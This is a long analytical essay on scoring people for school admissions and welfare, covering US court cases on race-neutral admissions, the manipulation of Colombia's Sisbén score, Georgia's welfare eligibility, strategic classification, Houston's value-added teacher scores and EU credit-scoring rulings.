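Under *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a challenger to a policy that does not mention race must show that officials intended to discriminate. Judges consider the history of the decision, what officials said, whether they departed from their usual procedure, and whether the policy "bears more heavily on one race than another". In 1979 the Supreme Court added that officials must have acted at least partly because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite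 of it. If the challenger proves intent, the policy must pass strict scrutiny, which very few policies survive.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race itself in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It allowed applicants to write about how race had affected their lives, but warned universities not to use essays "or other means" to restore what it had forbidden. It did not rule on whether a university may choose a race-neutral policy in order to increase diversity.

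In 2020 Fairfax County in Virginia dropped the entrance tests for Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school, reserved places for the top pupils of every middle school, and gave credit for poverty and other hardships. The Asian American share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%. In 2023 a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, upheld the policy two to one. King and Heytens (2023), the judges in the majority, noted that Asian Americans still received a larger share of offers than their share of applicants, which was about 49%.

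The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissented. According to K-12 Dive, they read the ruling to mean that "intentional racial discrimination is constitutional so long as it is not too severe".

In the second case, Boston had allocated most places at its three exam schools by ZIP code. A trial judge found that three of the school committee's seven members harboured some racial animus. The committee's chairman had mocked Asian names during a public hearing. The First Circuit still upheld the plan, because white and Asian American pupils continued to have more than their share of the places. The Supreme Court also declined to hear this case, in December 2024. Justice Gorsuch shared the dissenters' concerns but pointed out that Boston had already replaced the plan.

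Two other appeals courts have since disagreed with the First and Fourth Circuits. Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the Maryland parents' request for a hearing, describes both rulings. In New York, challengers said that the city had changed a scheme for low-income pupils in order to exclude Asian Americans, although Asian American admissions rose in some years. The Second Circuit held in 2024 that a racially motivated policy could be unlawful if it excluded particular pupils, even if it did not reduce the number admitted from their racial group. The Third Circuit took a similar view of Philadelphia's admissions rules in 2026.

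### Montgomery County's first new policy

Montgomery County, outside Washington, DC, has about 156,000 pupils and four selective middle-school programmes, two in science and mathematics and two in humanities. In 2013–14, Asian Americans were 14.8% of the county's pupils and held nearly half of the places in these programmes, while Black and Hispanic pupils were nearly half of the county's pupils and held less than 15% of the places.

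A consultancy, Metis Associates, reported in 2016 that the county should reconsider how it selected pupils. From 2018 the county tried a new system that it called the field test, which had three main features:

- The county screened every fifth-grader (aged about 10) and no longer waited for parents to apply.
- It took account of "peer groups". A pupil with at least 20 similarly able classmates was less likely to get a place, because her local school could run an advanced class for them.
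- From 2019 it used local norms, which rank a pupil against pupils at similar schools and not against everyone. The county sorted elementary schools into three bands by poverty and compared pupils only within their band.

The Asian American share of offers for the science programme at Takoma Park Middle School fell from 45.6% in 2015–17 to 31.5% in 2018–20, according to court papers collected in Association for Education Fairness' *Appendix* (2026).

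Part of this fall came before the new policy. The share fell from 52.3% in 2016 to 39.3% in 2017, the last year of the old system, and was 35.4% in 2020, the last year of the field test. The three-year average therefore fell by 14 percentage points, but the share fell by only 4 points between 2017 and 2020. The decline was larger in the humanities programme in the north of the county, where the average fell from 58.2% to 30.3%. At the northern science programme, the Asian American share fell by about a quarter, from 66.0% to 50.6%, although the petition claims that it fell by half at both northern programmes.

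White pupils gained the most at Takoma Park. Their share of offers rose from 33.2% to 41.5%, while the share for Black pupils rose from 8.1% to 13.4% and the share for Hispanic pupils from 6.1% to 8.8%. If the county wanted the programme to match the racial make-up of its schools, it chose a poor method. But the parents can fairly reply that a poor method doesn't rule out an attempt at racial balancing, and that Asian Americans were the only group to lose places at all four schools.

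Critics can also point to officials' own words. One board member said that opportunity should not simply be "blind and neutral", and that the county needed "controls" so that the programmes would reflect the community. At a 2018 meeting, the board's student member asked why the county did not adopt some form of affirmative action. The superintendent replied that the law stopped him from considering race, but that he could consider poverty. To a critic of proxies, that exchange suggests that poverty was standing in for race, while a defender would say that he was simply describing the law correctly.

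### Local norms and the lottery

The parents, organised as the Association for Education Fairness, sued in September 2020. By then the pandemic had made the in-person ability test impractical, so the county replaced the test and the peer groups with a lottery. The lottery was still in use in 2026 and is the policy now before the Supreme Court. The fall from 45.6% to 31.5% therefore relates to the earlier policy, which the county has abandoned.

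The county still screens all fifth-graders. To enter the lottery for a science programme, a pupil needs an A in the relevant subjects, an above-grade reading level, and a mathematics score at or above the 85th percentile for her poverty band. The county then draws names until the places run out. Pupils who miss out get advanced work at their local school.

Suppose the low-poverty and high-poverty bands each have 1,000 pupils. Roughly the top 150 in each band meet the test requirement, whatever their scores. Since scores are higher in the low-poverty schools, the 150th pupil there has a much better score than the 150th pupil in the high-poverty schools. Using data they got through a public records request, the parents calculated that a pupil at a low-poverty school had to reach the district's 93rd percentile in mathematics, while a pupil at a high-poverty school had to reach the 60th.

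A pupil at the 90th percentile of the district cannot enter the lottery from a low-poverty school, while a pupil at the 65th can enter from a high-poverty one. This is close to Roemer's rule of ranking people against others in the same circumstances, but with only three sets of circumstances. Like any school-level measure, it misjudges individuals, because a poor child at a rich school faces the highest bar and a rich child at a poor school faces the lowest. The county says it also considers whether a pupil receives free or reduced-price meals, but the court papers do not show how much this helps.

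The parents object because Asian American pupils are concentrated in a few low-poverty schools. Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) points out that local norms affect only who enters the draw, which is random and uses no information about race. That randomness doesn't answer the parents' objection, which is about who enters the draw.

### One result, five baselines

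In 2021, the first year of the lottery, Asian Americans received 26 of the 125 offers at Takoma Park, or 20.8%. Whether this counts as harm depends on the baseline used for comparison. The table shows how many offers they would have received if their share had matched each baseline.

| Baseline | Asian American share | Offers out of 125 | Actual result (26 offers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifth-graders screened in 2021 | 13.2% | about 17 | about 9 more |
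| Last year of the field test, 2020 | 35.4% | about 44 | about 18 fewer |
| Three years before the field test, 2015–17 | 45.6% | 57 | 31 fewer |
| Applicants in 2017, when parents applied | 31.7% | about 40 | about 14 fewer |
| Top scorers in fifth-grade mathematics, 2019 | about 35% | about 44 | about 18 fewer |

The Fourth Circuit uses the first baseline, and by that measure Asian Americans did better than average. Compared with either earlier policy, they lost many places. The last row is closest to what the parents think is fair, but it covers the whole county, while Takoma Park serves the southern half, where a smaller share of pupils are Asian American.

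The Fourth Circuit compares a group's share of offers with its share of applicants. A district can change that baseline by changing who counts as an applicant, as the first and fourth rows show. In 2017, when parents had to apply, Asian Americans were 31.7% of applicants and received 39.3% of offers, or 1.24 times their share of applicants. The county later counted every fifth-grader as an applicant, including children whose families had no interest in the programme, and the Asian American share of the pool fell to 19.2% by 2019 and 13.2% by 2021. In 2021 Asian Americans received 20.8% of offers, or 1.58 times their share of the pool. By the court's measure their position had improved, although their share of offers had nearly halved.

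One year of a lottery is also weak evidence for either side, because luck alone could easily have produced 20 or 32 offers instead of 26. The board cites the same year to claim that the Asian American share rose at two of the four schools. But in the trial judge's table it rose at only one, from 24.3% to 32.0%. At the other school the board seems to have in mind, it fell from 23.9% to 22.3%.

### The rulings and the question before the Court

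Judge Paula Xinis used both kinds of baseline in the same lawsuit and reached opposite results. In 2021 she compared the field test with the earlier policy and allowed the parents' case to go ahead. In 2022, with the lottery now at issue, she compared offers with the applicant pool and dismissed the case. Judge Toby Heytens had persuaded her with his argument in the Thomas Jefferson case that a before-and-after comparison makes the old policy's results the minimum for every later policy. A district would then find it very hard to replace a test that had unintentionally favoured one group.

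Her second reason for dismissing the case was that nothing in the complaint suggested a racial motive for the lottery. A new superintendent was in charge, a staff working group had designed the policy, and the pandemic explained the timing.

On 3 February 2026 the Fourth Circuit affirmed her decision in a short unsigned opinion, without hearing oral argument. The parents had conceded that they could not satisfy the applicant-pool test, and the judges said the Thomas Jefferson ruling bound them. They did not discuss the evidence of intent.

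The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case on 19 October 2026. The parents had asked whether they must show any disparate impact, meaning a heavier burden on one group, before a court may look at intent. The docket for *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026) shows that the justices accepted the narrower question of whether someone who challenges a neutral admissions policy "must establish that the targeted racial group suffered an aggregate disparate impact", with the impact measured "relative to its share of the applicant pool".

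The Court could answer no without deciding which other baseline is right or whether a challenger needs to show any effect on the group as a whole. A win for the parents could revive their lawsuit (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*), but it would not end the lottery. They would still have to show that the county had a racial motive.

As of 5 December 2026, the docket listed no date for oral argument. The parents' main brief is due on 10 December and the school board's on 19 January 2027, so a decision by the summer of 2027 seems likely.

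### Intent, effect, and compared with what

Both sides accept that a racial effect alone does not make a neutral policy unconstitutional, but they disagree about what else a challenger must prove. The school board thinks a challenger must prove both a racial motive and a heavier burden on her group. It considers the applicant pool the sensible comparison for measuring that burden in this case. The parents think a racial motive and harm to particular pupils should be enough. They argue that equal protection is an individual right, so an Asian American girl whom officials excluded because of her race should not have to show that enough others in her group lost places too.

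Two districts could adopt identical local norms, with identical results, for different reasons. Officials in the first want to help poor children, while officials in the second write to one another that there are too many Asian Americans in the programme. If a court uses the earlier policy as its baseline, both policies have an adverse effect on Asian Americans, but only the second is unlawful, because of its motive. If the court uses the applicant pool instead, and Asian Americans still get more than their share of places, both are lawful. So the choice of baseline should change the result only where there is good evidence of a racial motive. In that situation the applicant-pool test seems hard to defend as an absolute requirement, because it protects officials who have admitted such a motive.

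An early test of effect still has some merit, because motives are expensive to litigate. School boards discuss race constantly, often because the law requires them to report results by race. Without such a test, a careless remark at a public meeting could put a district through years of lawsuits over a policy it adopted for other reasons. Some districts would probably stop trying to help poor pupils.

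It is also unclear what counts as a racial motive. When places are limited, a district that wants more Black and Hispanic pupils must accept fewer pupils from other groups. Students for Fair Admissions regards wanting to include one group and wanting to exclude another as the same aim, while Hellman and others see a real difference between them. The Supreme Court has not settled this, and it can answer the question it accepted without doing so.

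A fairly practical way to judge a policy is to ask whether officials would have chosen it if it had made no difference to the racial totals. The field test looks doubtful by this standard, because board members complained when the number of Black and Hispanic pupils hardly changed. There is much less evidence about the lottery. The board can also cite *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), in which the Supreme Court found that Haitian immigrants were unlikely to prove a racial motive for ending their protected status, despite openly hostile remarks by officials, because the government had a strong neutral explanation.

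The board's neutral explanation is the pandemic, which explains why the county dropped an in-person test and perhaps why it drew names at random, but not why it kept ranking pupils within poverty bands. Montgomery County Board of Education calls the lottery "nothing like" the field test, partly because local norms now apply at the screening stage and not at the final selection. That change in how the county uses the bands doesn't explain why it kept them. If the parents win, the lower courts will probably have to decide whether the county kept the bands because of poverty, race, or both.

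## The case for keeping the formula secret

The parents in Montgomery County could calculate the scores their children needed because they knew the county's rules and got its data through a public records request. Colombians cannot do the same with Sisbén, their country's welfare score. In 2019 the Karisma Foundation, a Colombian digital rights group, asked which variables the newest version used, and the national planning department refused to say. According to *Experimenting with poverty* (Lopez, 2020), the department said disclosure could lead to fraud and endanger "the macroeconomic and financial stability of the country".

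The second reason seems exaggerated, but fraud is a serious worry. Suppose a benefit goes to households that score 47 or less, and everyone knows that a tiled floor adds two points more than a cement one. A family with a tiled floor and a score of 49 has a reason to hide the tiles, and a mayor who wants the family's votes has a reason to tell a clerk to record cement. Floor material is a useful proxy only while people report it without thinking about the score. Once they think about the score, the benefit goes to those who are best at manipulating their answers or who know an official. If the budget is fixed, poor families who answered honestly lose their places.

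### What Sisbén decides

Colombia introduced Sisbén in 1994. Interviewers went from door to door in poor neighbourhoods, and municipal staff typed the answers into a central government computer program that calculated a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Until 2002 the score was used mainly to decide who got subsidised health insurance, and the cut-off for urban families was 47.

Other programmes then adopted the score. Lopez counts 18 national programmes that used it, many with their own cut-offs. Four programmes for the poorest, including the cash benefit Families in Action, had cut-offs of about 30 or lower. The cut-off for a payment to poor old people was about 39, and those for subsidised health insurance and student loans were above 50. Many families depended on the score for several kinds of help at once.

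Camacho and Conover (2011) published the first version's complete formula in an appendix table to *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*. The table shows how much some false answers would have lowered a family's score, and which records could expose those answers.

| Fact | True answer | False answer | Change in score | Records that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Tiles | Cement | −2.2 | None |
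| Income per head | 60% of the minimum wage | 30% | −3.2 | Payroll records, for formal jobs only |
| Highest earner's schooling | Finished secondary | Finished primary | −3.9 | School records |
| Toilet | Connected to a sewer | Latrine | −4.4 | Utility records |
| Highest earner's job | Insured, at a firm of 10 or more | Self-employed, uninsured | −7.0 | Social security records |

Any one of these lies would have brought a family on 49 below the cut-off.

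### How a gap in the scores reveals manipulation

Camacho and Conover could detect manipulation without proving that any particular score was false. Household circumstances vary gradually, so about as many families should score 47 as 48. Suppose there are 1,000 families at every score from 45 to 50. If officials lower the scores of 200 families at each of 48, 49 and 50, and spread them evenly over 45, 46 and 47, there will be 1,200 families at each score from 45 to the cut-off at 47, and 800 at each score from 48 to 50. That gap is hard to explain without manipulation, because nothing about being poor changes at 47.

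In the 2010 draft of their paper, Camacho and Conover examined records of about 18 million people municipalities interviewed in urban areas between 1994 and 2003. For each year, they estimated how much the percentage of people at each score dropped at the cut-off. From 1994 to 1997, the drop was at most 0.08 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Some time after July 1997, the planning department gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. The drop grew to 0.87 points in 1998 and 1.68 in 2001. If 3% of people would otherwise have been at each score near the cut-off, a drop of 1.68 points means about 3.8% were at each score just below it and 2.2% at each score just above.

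The economists also tested innocent explanations. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and the resulting scores do not cluster below 47. Colombia had a recession in 1999, but the economists found no gap when they applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003. The municipalities also did not shift their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods over time.

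Some of the manipulation was crude. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Their records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk. Across the country, about 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey.

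Another possible method was to enter the wrong minimum wage. The program compared each family's income with the figure the clerk typed in, so a figure that was too high made everyone look poorer. For about 446,000 households, the recorded score doesn't match the answers on this item, though some clerks may have made mistakes.

Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about 3 million people had their scores changed, a number equal to a third of those who should have qualified. They put the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget. They acknowledge that some of these people may have been in real need, in which case the cheating corrected a fault in the formula.

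The timing is strong evidence that the formula made cheating easier for officials, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Many voters at first believed an interview was enough to qualify, and before 1998 municipalities held unusually many interviews around elections. As voters learned that they needed a low score, mayors had more reason to supply one. Municipal offices also had the software from the start, so a patient clerk could have found the answers that produced a low score by trial and error.

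### Close elections and local oversight

Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party or run for another office later. Camacho and Conover compared the gap in the six months before each mayoral election with the winner's margin in the previous election. When competition was one standard deviation stronger, the gap was almost a fifth of a standard deviation larger. They found no such link in the preceding six months, or in the same months a year earlier. This pattern fits vote-buying well. The estimate uses only 132 observations, so its size is uncertain.

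In the appendix to their published paper, Camacho and Conover report a smaller gap in municipalities with more community organisations and more newspaper readers. Supporters of openness can cite this, but the effect is tiny. A municipality one standard deviation higher on either measure had a gap only about 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations smaller. The result also concerns local scrutiny in general, not publication of the formula, which officials had received but newspaper readers had not.

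### The secret versions

In 2003 the government introduced a second version, with new questions and a secret formula, and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. It made these changes together, so it is hard to tell how much secrecy contributed. Secrecy did not end the cheating. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents individuals manipulating the second version.

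A third version followed, and in 2018 the government began interviews for the fourth, which replaced points with four groups. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) identifies its method as quantile gradient boosting, a form of machine learning. Gradient boosting adds together many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. A quantile model predicts a chosen point in the range of incomes among similar households, such as the median, rather than the average that an ordinary regression predicts. Nobody could print such a model as a short table of points, because the effect of one answer, such as having a tiled floor, can depend on all the others.

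Colombians can see the 77 questions, but they do not know which answers count or how much. In *Recomendaciones de derechos humanos para la regulación del uso de datos*, written for Karisma, Lopez-Solano (2023) objects that the planning department bases this secrecy on a 2003 study that had little evidence. The study attributed manipulation to municipal authorities and mentioned foreign experience without references. It also proposed decoy questions so that people could not tell which answers mattered. Lopez-Solano wants the government to publish the rules and explain them in terms that poor people can understand.

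The point about municipal authorities is good because hiding a formula from the public does not stop officials who can learn it at work. But Camacho and Conover have since supplied much of the evidence the 2003 study lacked. Decoy questions seem a poor remedy in any case, because they collect private information the government does not need.

The government also has a defence against cheating that does not depend on secrecy. It compares people's answers with at least 36 databases, including records of pensions, school enrolment, vehicles and utilities. Lopez reports that an earlier comparison with pension and health records flagged 653,000 cases of people who appeared to have high incomes or to be dead. A flag doesn't prove cheating, because the mistake may be in the other database.

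### The registry that is supposed to replace Sisbén

The government created a successor to Sisbén, the Social Registry of Households, by decree in June 2020. The IDB describes it as covering the whole population by linking public and private records. One part of it, an income registry called the RUI, is supposed to take over the classification of households from Sisbén.

The handover has gone badly. *Gobierno aplaza la implementación del RUI hasta 2027 y mantiene el Sisbén* (Erazo Velasquez, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the planning department was preparing a decree to delay the RUI until 2027 so that it could correct distortions in the classification. The headline of Pulzo's *¿El Sisbén sigue en pie?* (2026) links the delay to thousands of complaints. In October, *RUI* (Rodríguez Sánchez, 2026) still gave 31 October as the end of the transition, while Noticias RCN's *Gobierno de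 De la Espriella fija nueva fecha para la entrada* (2026) reported that the new government had set another date. Sisbén is probably still the official system in December 2026, though the press reports partly conflict.

If the registry works, it will weaken the case for secrecy, because a family cannot easily falsify an income that the government takes from payroll records. But 47% of Colombian workers have informal jobs, according to Lopez, and the government would still have to estimate the incomes of many of them.

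### Georgia, where households did the manipulating

The Colombian data mostly show cheating by officials. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) documents cheating by households in Georgia. Georgia's poverty benefit falls in steps as a household's score rises, with an especially large drop at 65,000. A household that thinks its score is wrong can ask for another interview after a year.

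The first scores showed no gap at 65,000, but the final scores bunched just below it. About 10% of households just below the cut-off had asked for another interview, compared with 30% of those just above. Interviews that the agency started showed no such jump. Households that asked for a new interview were much less likely to report livestock the second time, while their land and buildings stayed the same. Most likely they had sold or hidden the animals before the inspector came. Even without knowing the weights, a family can guess that owning livestock makes it look richer.

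The households that responded to the cut-off were more often rural, and slightly poorer than others with similar scores, so the people who manipulate their scores are not always well off. The study's conservative estimate of the cost is 25% of the initial spending on the households it covered.

Treating every request for a new interview as attempted manipulation is too harsh. A family just above a cut-off has a strong reason to correct an honest mistake, while a family just below has a reason to keep quiet about one, so fair appeals would also produce a gap at the cut-off. The missing livestock are better evidence of manipulation, though a family that sold its only cow because it needed the money was not cheating.

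McConnell and Millán-Quijano describe the household's decision with a short formula. It asks for another interview if

p(1 − q)G − qL > C,

where p is the chance that the interview raises its benefit, q the chance that the agency catches it lying, G the gain, L the loss if caught, and C the cost of asking. Take a gain of 100, a loss of 200 and a cost of 10. If p is 50% and q is 5%, the left side is 47.5 − 10 = 37.5, so the household asks.

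Secrecy lowers p, because the household has to guess which answers count. If p falls to 20%, the left side is 19 − 10 = 9, which is too low for the household to bother. Checking raises q. With p back at 50% and q at 25%, the left side is 37.5 − 50 = −12.5, so checking deters the household even when it knows the formula. Secrecy hardly lowers p for a mayor whose staff run the software.

### When disclosure harms accuracy, and when secrecy does

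Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, after the title of a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. An institution chooses a rule, and people change what it measures about them if the benefit is worth the effort or expense. The institution tries to choose a rule that still works after people respond to it.

A government might want to help every household with a true score of 47 or less. The benefit is worth 100 to each household, and each point of faking costs 20. If the government publishes a cut-off of 47, households with true scores up to 52 will fake their way in. If it publishes 42 instead, only households with true scores up to 47 will find it worthwhile to reach the cut-off. The benefit then goes to the intended households even though the rule is public, but poor households with true scores between 42 and 47 have to fake to get it, and those who refuse to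 lie get nothing.

Adjusting the cut-off to offset faking fails when some people can fake more cheaply than others. Suppose a benefit is worth 100, and the mayor's friends pay 10 for each point they take off their scores while everyone else pays 50. A cut-off of 42 then admits friends with true scores up to 52, but other people only up to 44. No single cut-off can correct for both groups. Disclosing the formula does the most harm when faking is cheap, especially if it is cheapest for people who aren't poor.

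Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues showed in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) that secrecy can also reduce accuracy. People who cannot see the rule guess at it from what happened to others, and the institution can no longer predict how they will respond. In the example, the government might set the cut-off at 42 because it expects faking, but keep the number secret. A household with a true score of 45 that still believes the cut-off is 47 does nothing, and the government turns it away, while a friend of the mayor who has heard the real number gets in.

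According to this theory, secrecy improves accuracy mainly when answers are easy to fake, officials cannot leak the rule, and the public cannot guess it. Officials could leak the rule for Sisbén's first version, and Georgia's experience suggests that the public can guess the rules behind many welfare scores.

Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight have worked on an alternative that sets each fact's weight partly by how easily people can change it. In a field experiment in Kenya, rules built this way did better than ordinary machine-learning rules. They are somewhat less accurate when people answer honestly, but they can still work after the formula is published.

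### What an institution can publish safely

Sisbén's first formula counted a sewer connection, an insured job and a secondary education, which all leave records outside the mayor's office. A government that checks those records can publish their weights with little risk of false answers. Checking a floor or a refrigerator requires a visit, which is no protection if the supervisor is part of the fraud. The government could give such items less weight and send inspectors from elsewhere to a random sample of homes. It should keep the list of those homes secret, since a mayor who knew it could make sure that only those homes were recorded honestly.

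Scoring people on verified facts can still create bad incentives. If an insured job adds seven points, a worker near the cut-off has a reason to stay in the informal economy. Secrecy removes that incentive only if she doesn't suspect that the job counts, and most people probably would suspect it.

Universities have less reason to keep their admissions formula secret, because applicants cannot easily fake the school they attended or a verified record of free school meals. Applicants could more easily invent claims that nobody can check, such as looking after a sick parent, but hiding the weight of these claims would hardly help, because anyone can guess that they count in an applicant's favour.

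Secrecy also hides errors and sometimes cheating. Camacho and Conover had the formula, so they were able to find impossible scores, such as whole numbers that it could not produce. Petterson found the fault in the Area Deprivation Index from its published coefficients. Without a formula, researchers can still look for a gap at the cut-off if they have detailed scores, but not if the government releases only the four groups. A government that fears publishing its formula could give the current version and the detailed scores to an independent auditor, and publish each version after retiring it.

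### Trade secrets, privacy and stigma

A company that sells a score may want to keep its formula secret so that rivals can't copy it. CollegeVine calls its index proprietary, and Landscape once relied on a commercial crime index. This is a reasonable ground for the seller but a weak one for an institution that uses the score to decide about people, because the institution can demand disclosure before it buys or build its own score from public data. It doesn't apply to a government that designs its own welfare score, since the government has no competitors. Courts have begun to weigh the seller's reason for secrecy against a person's right to an explanation.

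Privacy is a good reason to protect people's answers, but a list of weights reveals nothing about anyone. However, a complex model can sometimes leak details of the people whose data trained it. Showing one member of a household how officials calculated its score may also reveal another member's income or illness, which could be dangerous if one of them is violent. A government can handle these cases by limiting what it shows, without hiding the whole formula. Colombia's planning department is also in a poor position to cite privacy. Lopez-Solano describes an agreement, obtained by Karisma in 2019, that gave the department credit records from the company Experian in exchange for Sisbén data that were not confidential, to help banks target loans at poor communities.

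The argument from stigma is that a girl may feel labelled if she learns that a university scored her 94 out of 100 for hardship. Shame does affect behaviour. For example, it keeps some English parents from registering for free school meals. But hiding the number from her does not remove the label, because the admissions officer still sees it. A university worried about this could keep the number from her teachers and classmates, and let her decide whether to look.

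## The case for letting people check and contest their score

An institution that hides a score gives up the help of the person most likely to notice a mistake in it. A mother knows that she sold her car last year, or that her home has fewer rooms than the clerk wrote down. If she never learns what the agency has on file, the mistake remains and may cost her a benefit every month.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing the score on whole groups. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias in the hospital software only because they had thousands of patients' scores and medical records. And an institution doesn't have to defend weights that outsiders can't see, so an agency can treat a radio as a sign of comfort for years without anyone asking why.

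But people mostly look for errors that hurt them. Suppose mistakes let 5,000 households into a programme and keep out another 5,000 that should qualify. Only the households left out have a reason to complain. If they all complain and succeed, the programme grows by 5,000 households. If its budget is fixed, it must then make the cut-off stricter, and some poor families whose scores were correct lose their places. So an agency that lets people correct their scores should also check a random sample of files, including those of people who are happy with the result.

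### Five things an institution can disclose

An institution can be open about one part of a score and secretive about the rest.

| What people learn | What they can do with it | What they still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| That a score exists | Ask about it or complain | Find a mistake |
| The inputs, including the facts on file about them | Correct a wrong fact | Tell whether the correction matters |
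| The formula and its weights | Look for double counting and argue about the weights | Work out their own score, unless they also know their inputs |
| Their own score | See how close they are to a cut-off | Know the reason for it |
| Its effect on the decision | Judge whether contesting it is worth the trouble | Tell whether it is right |

The College Board described the inputs to its adversity score but did not show applicants their own values, and Kenya's health authority published its general formula without the weights. Both had some grounds for calling their scores transparent, but the people scored could not check them.

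People who can see both their score and the formula behind it can find errors that they could not find from either alone. Suppose a welfare agency starts every household at 30 points, adds 8 for a car, 3 for a refrigerator and 2 for each room, and pays a benefit to households below 47. A family with a refrigerator, four rooms and no car should score 30 + 3 + 8 = 41, but the agency's letter says 49. The extra 8 points suggest that the agency has recorded a car.

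Families could also work out the weights of such a simple formula by comparing their letters, because two households that differ only in whether they own a car would have scores 8 points apart. An agency that tells people their inputs and exact scores therefore discloses most of a simple formula, even if it doesn't publish it.

### Why a published method may not be enough

A score can be written as

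s = f(x, w, D),

where f is the method of calculation, x the facts about the person, w the weights, and D the data about everyone she is compared with. An institution that publishes only f has described its score, but nobody can recalculate it.

D is the easiest part to overlook. Landscape's final percentiles, for example, depended on the averages of all the other census tracts, so an applicant could not have calculated hers from her own neighbourhood's figures. The College Board could have solved this by publishing a table of the final percentile for each average, without revealing anything private. Researchers would still have needed every tract's figures to check the table.

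The institution also has to say which version it used. If an agency changes its weights in March, a family with a letter from January needs the old weights to check its score.

A score that anyone can recalculate may still be a bad measure. The Area Deprivation Index, for example, exaggerates the effect of house prices even though its coefficients are public. Recalculating a score shows whether an institution followed its own formula, but not whether the formula makes sense. People can argue about that much more easily once they have seen the formula.

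### Houston's teachers and the secret formula

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered what a public body owes to people whom it judges by a score they cannot check. The court explains how the district used the score, which rated teachers rather than disadvantage, between 2011 and 2015.

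The software company SAS compared the progress of each teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. In simplified form,

index = (pupils' average progress − state average) / standard error.

If a teacher's pupils made 4 points less progress than average and the standard error was 2.5, her index would be −1.6, which the district called "below" expectation. With a standard error of 1.9, the index would be −2.1, or "well below".

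Pupils' progress made up half of a teacher's appraisal until 2014 and 30% in 2014–15. In 2012 the district made low scores grounds for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It fell well short of that goal, as only 20% to 25% of those teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

SAS treated the formula as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which admitted that it never audited the scores. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them. The district conceded that no teacher could reproduce her score from this information. The teachers' expert also failed to reproduce the scores, despite having much more access to the computer code than any teacher.

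A teacher who did find a mistake could not get it corrected promptly. The district explained that it would have to pay SAS to repeat the analysis for everyone, and that this might change all the other teachers' results. Judge Stephen Smith found the possible changes more worrying than the cost. If one wrong score could alter all the others, a teacher could be sure of her own score only by checking the data behind everyone's. In a district with thousands of teachers, one mistake would probably move the other scores very little. But a teacher at −2.01 received a worse rating than one at −1.99, so even a small change could alter a rating.

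The US Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process of law, and a teacher's contract gives her a property interest in her job. Courts had already ruled that a dismissed teacher must be told the reason in enough detail "to show any error that may exist". Smith relied mainly on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests found traces of cocaine. The samples were destroyed before the men could have them tested independently, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. A description of the laboratory's general methods was no substitute for the samples, and Smith thought that teachers likewise needed the data and the formula, not just a description of SAS's general methods.

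The district argued that teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith accepted this but said the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". This is a good answer to vendors of secret scores, who can keep their formulas even if public bodies have to stop using their products to dismiss people.

The teachers lost their other claims. They had argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers, but one of their own experts conceded fairly good evidence of a link between the scores and teachers' effect on test results. Smith ruled that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The ruling therefore gave teachers some protection against scores they could not check, but hardly any against scores that were merely unreliable.

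Smith had only decided that the due process claim could go to trial, and it never did. The district, which had ended its contract with SAS in 2016, settled in October 2017 and paid $237,000 in legal fees. Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on "unverifiable" scores. According to the teachers' union in AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the restriction lasts as long as teachers cannot independently test or challenge the scores, so the district could return to value-added scores if a vendor disclosed its method.

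Amrein-Beardsley, a researcher who gave evidence in the case, calls the ruling a significant departure from earlier federal decisions. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it protects people who already have something the state wants to take away. A family that loses a benefit because of a secret score could make a similar argument, but a college applicant would find that much harder because she has no property interest in a place she hopes to get.

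### European rulings on credit scores

In the European Union, the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Someone who faces such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies that sell scores argued that these rules didn't apply to them, because they supplied only a number and their clients made the decision.

When a woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about her score, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) describes the German judges' concern that SCHUFA said it had made no decision, while the lender that had made the decision didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The woman therefore could not get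 an explanation from either. American applicants had the same difficulty getting an explanation from the College Board and the colleges.

The court closed this gap in December 2023. Its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that producing a score is itself an automated decision if clients give the score "a determining role". The test in the ruling itself, which Michalsons quotes, is whether the client "draws strongly" on the score.

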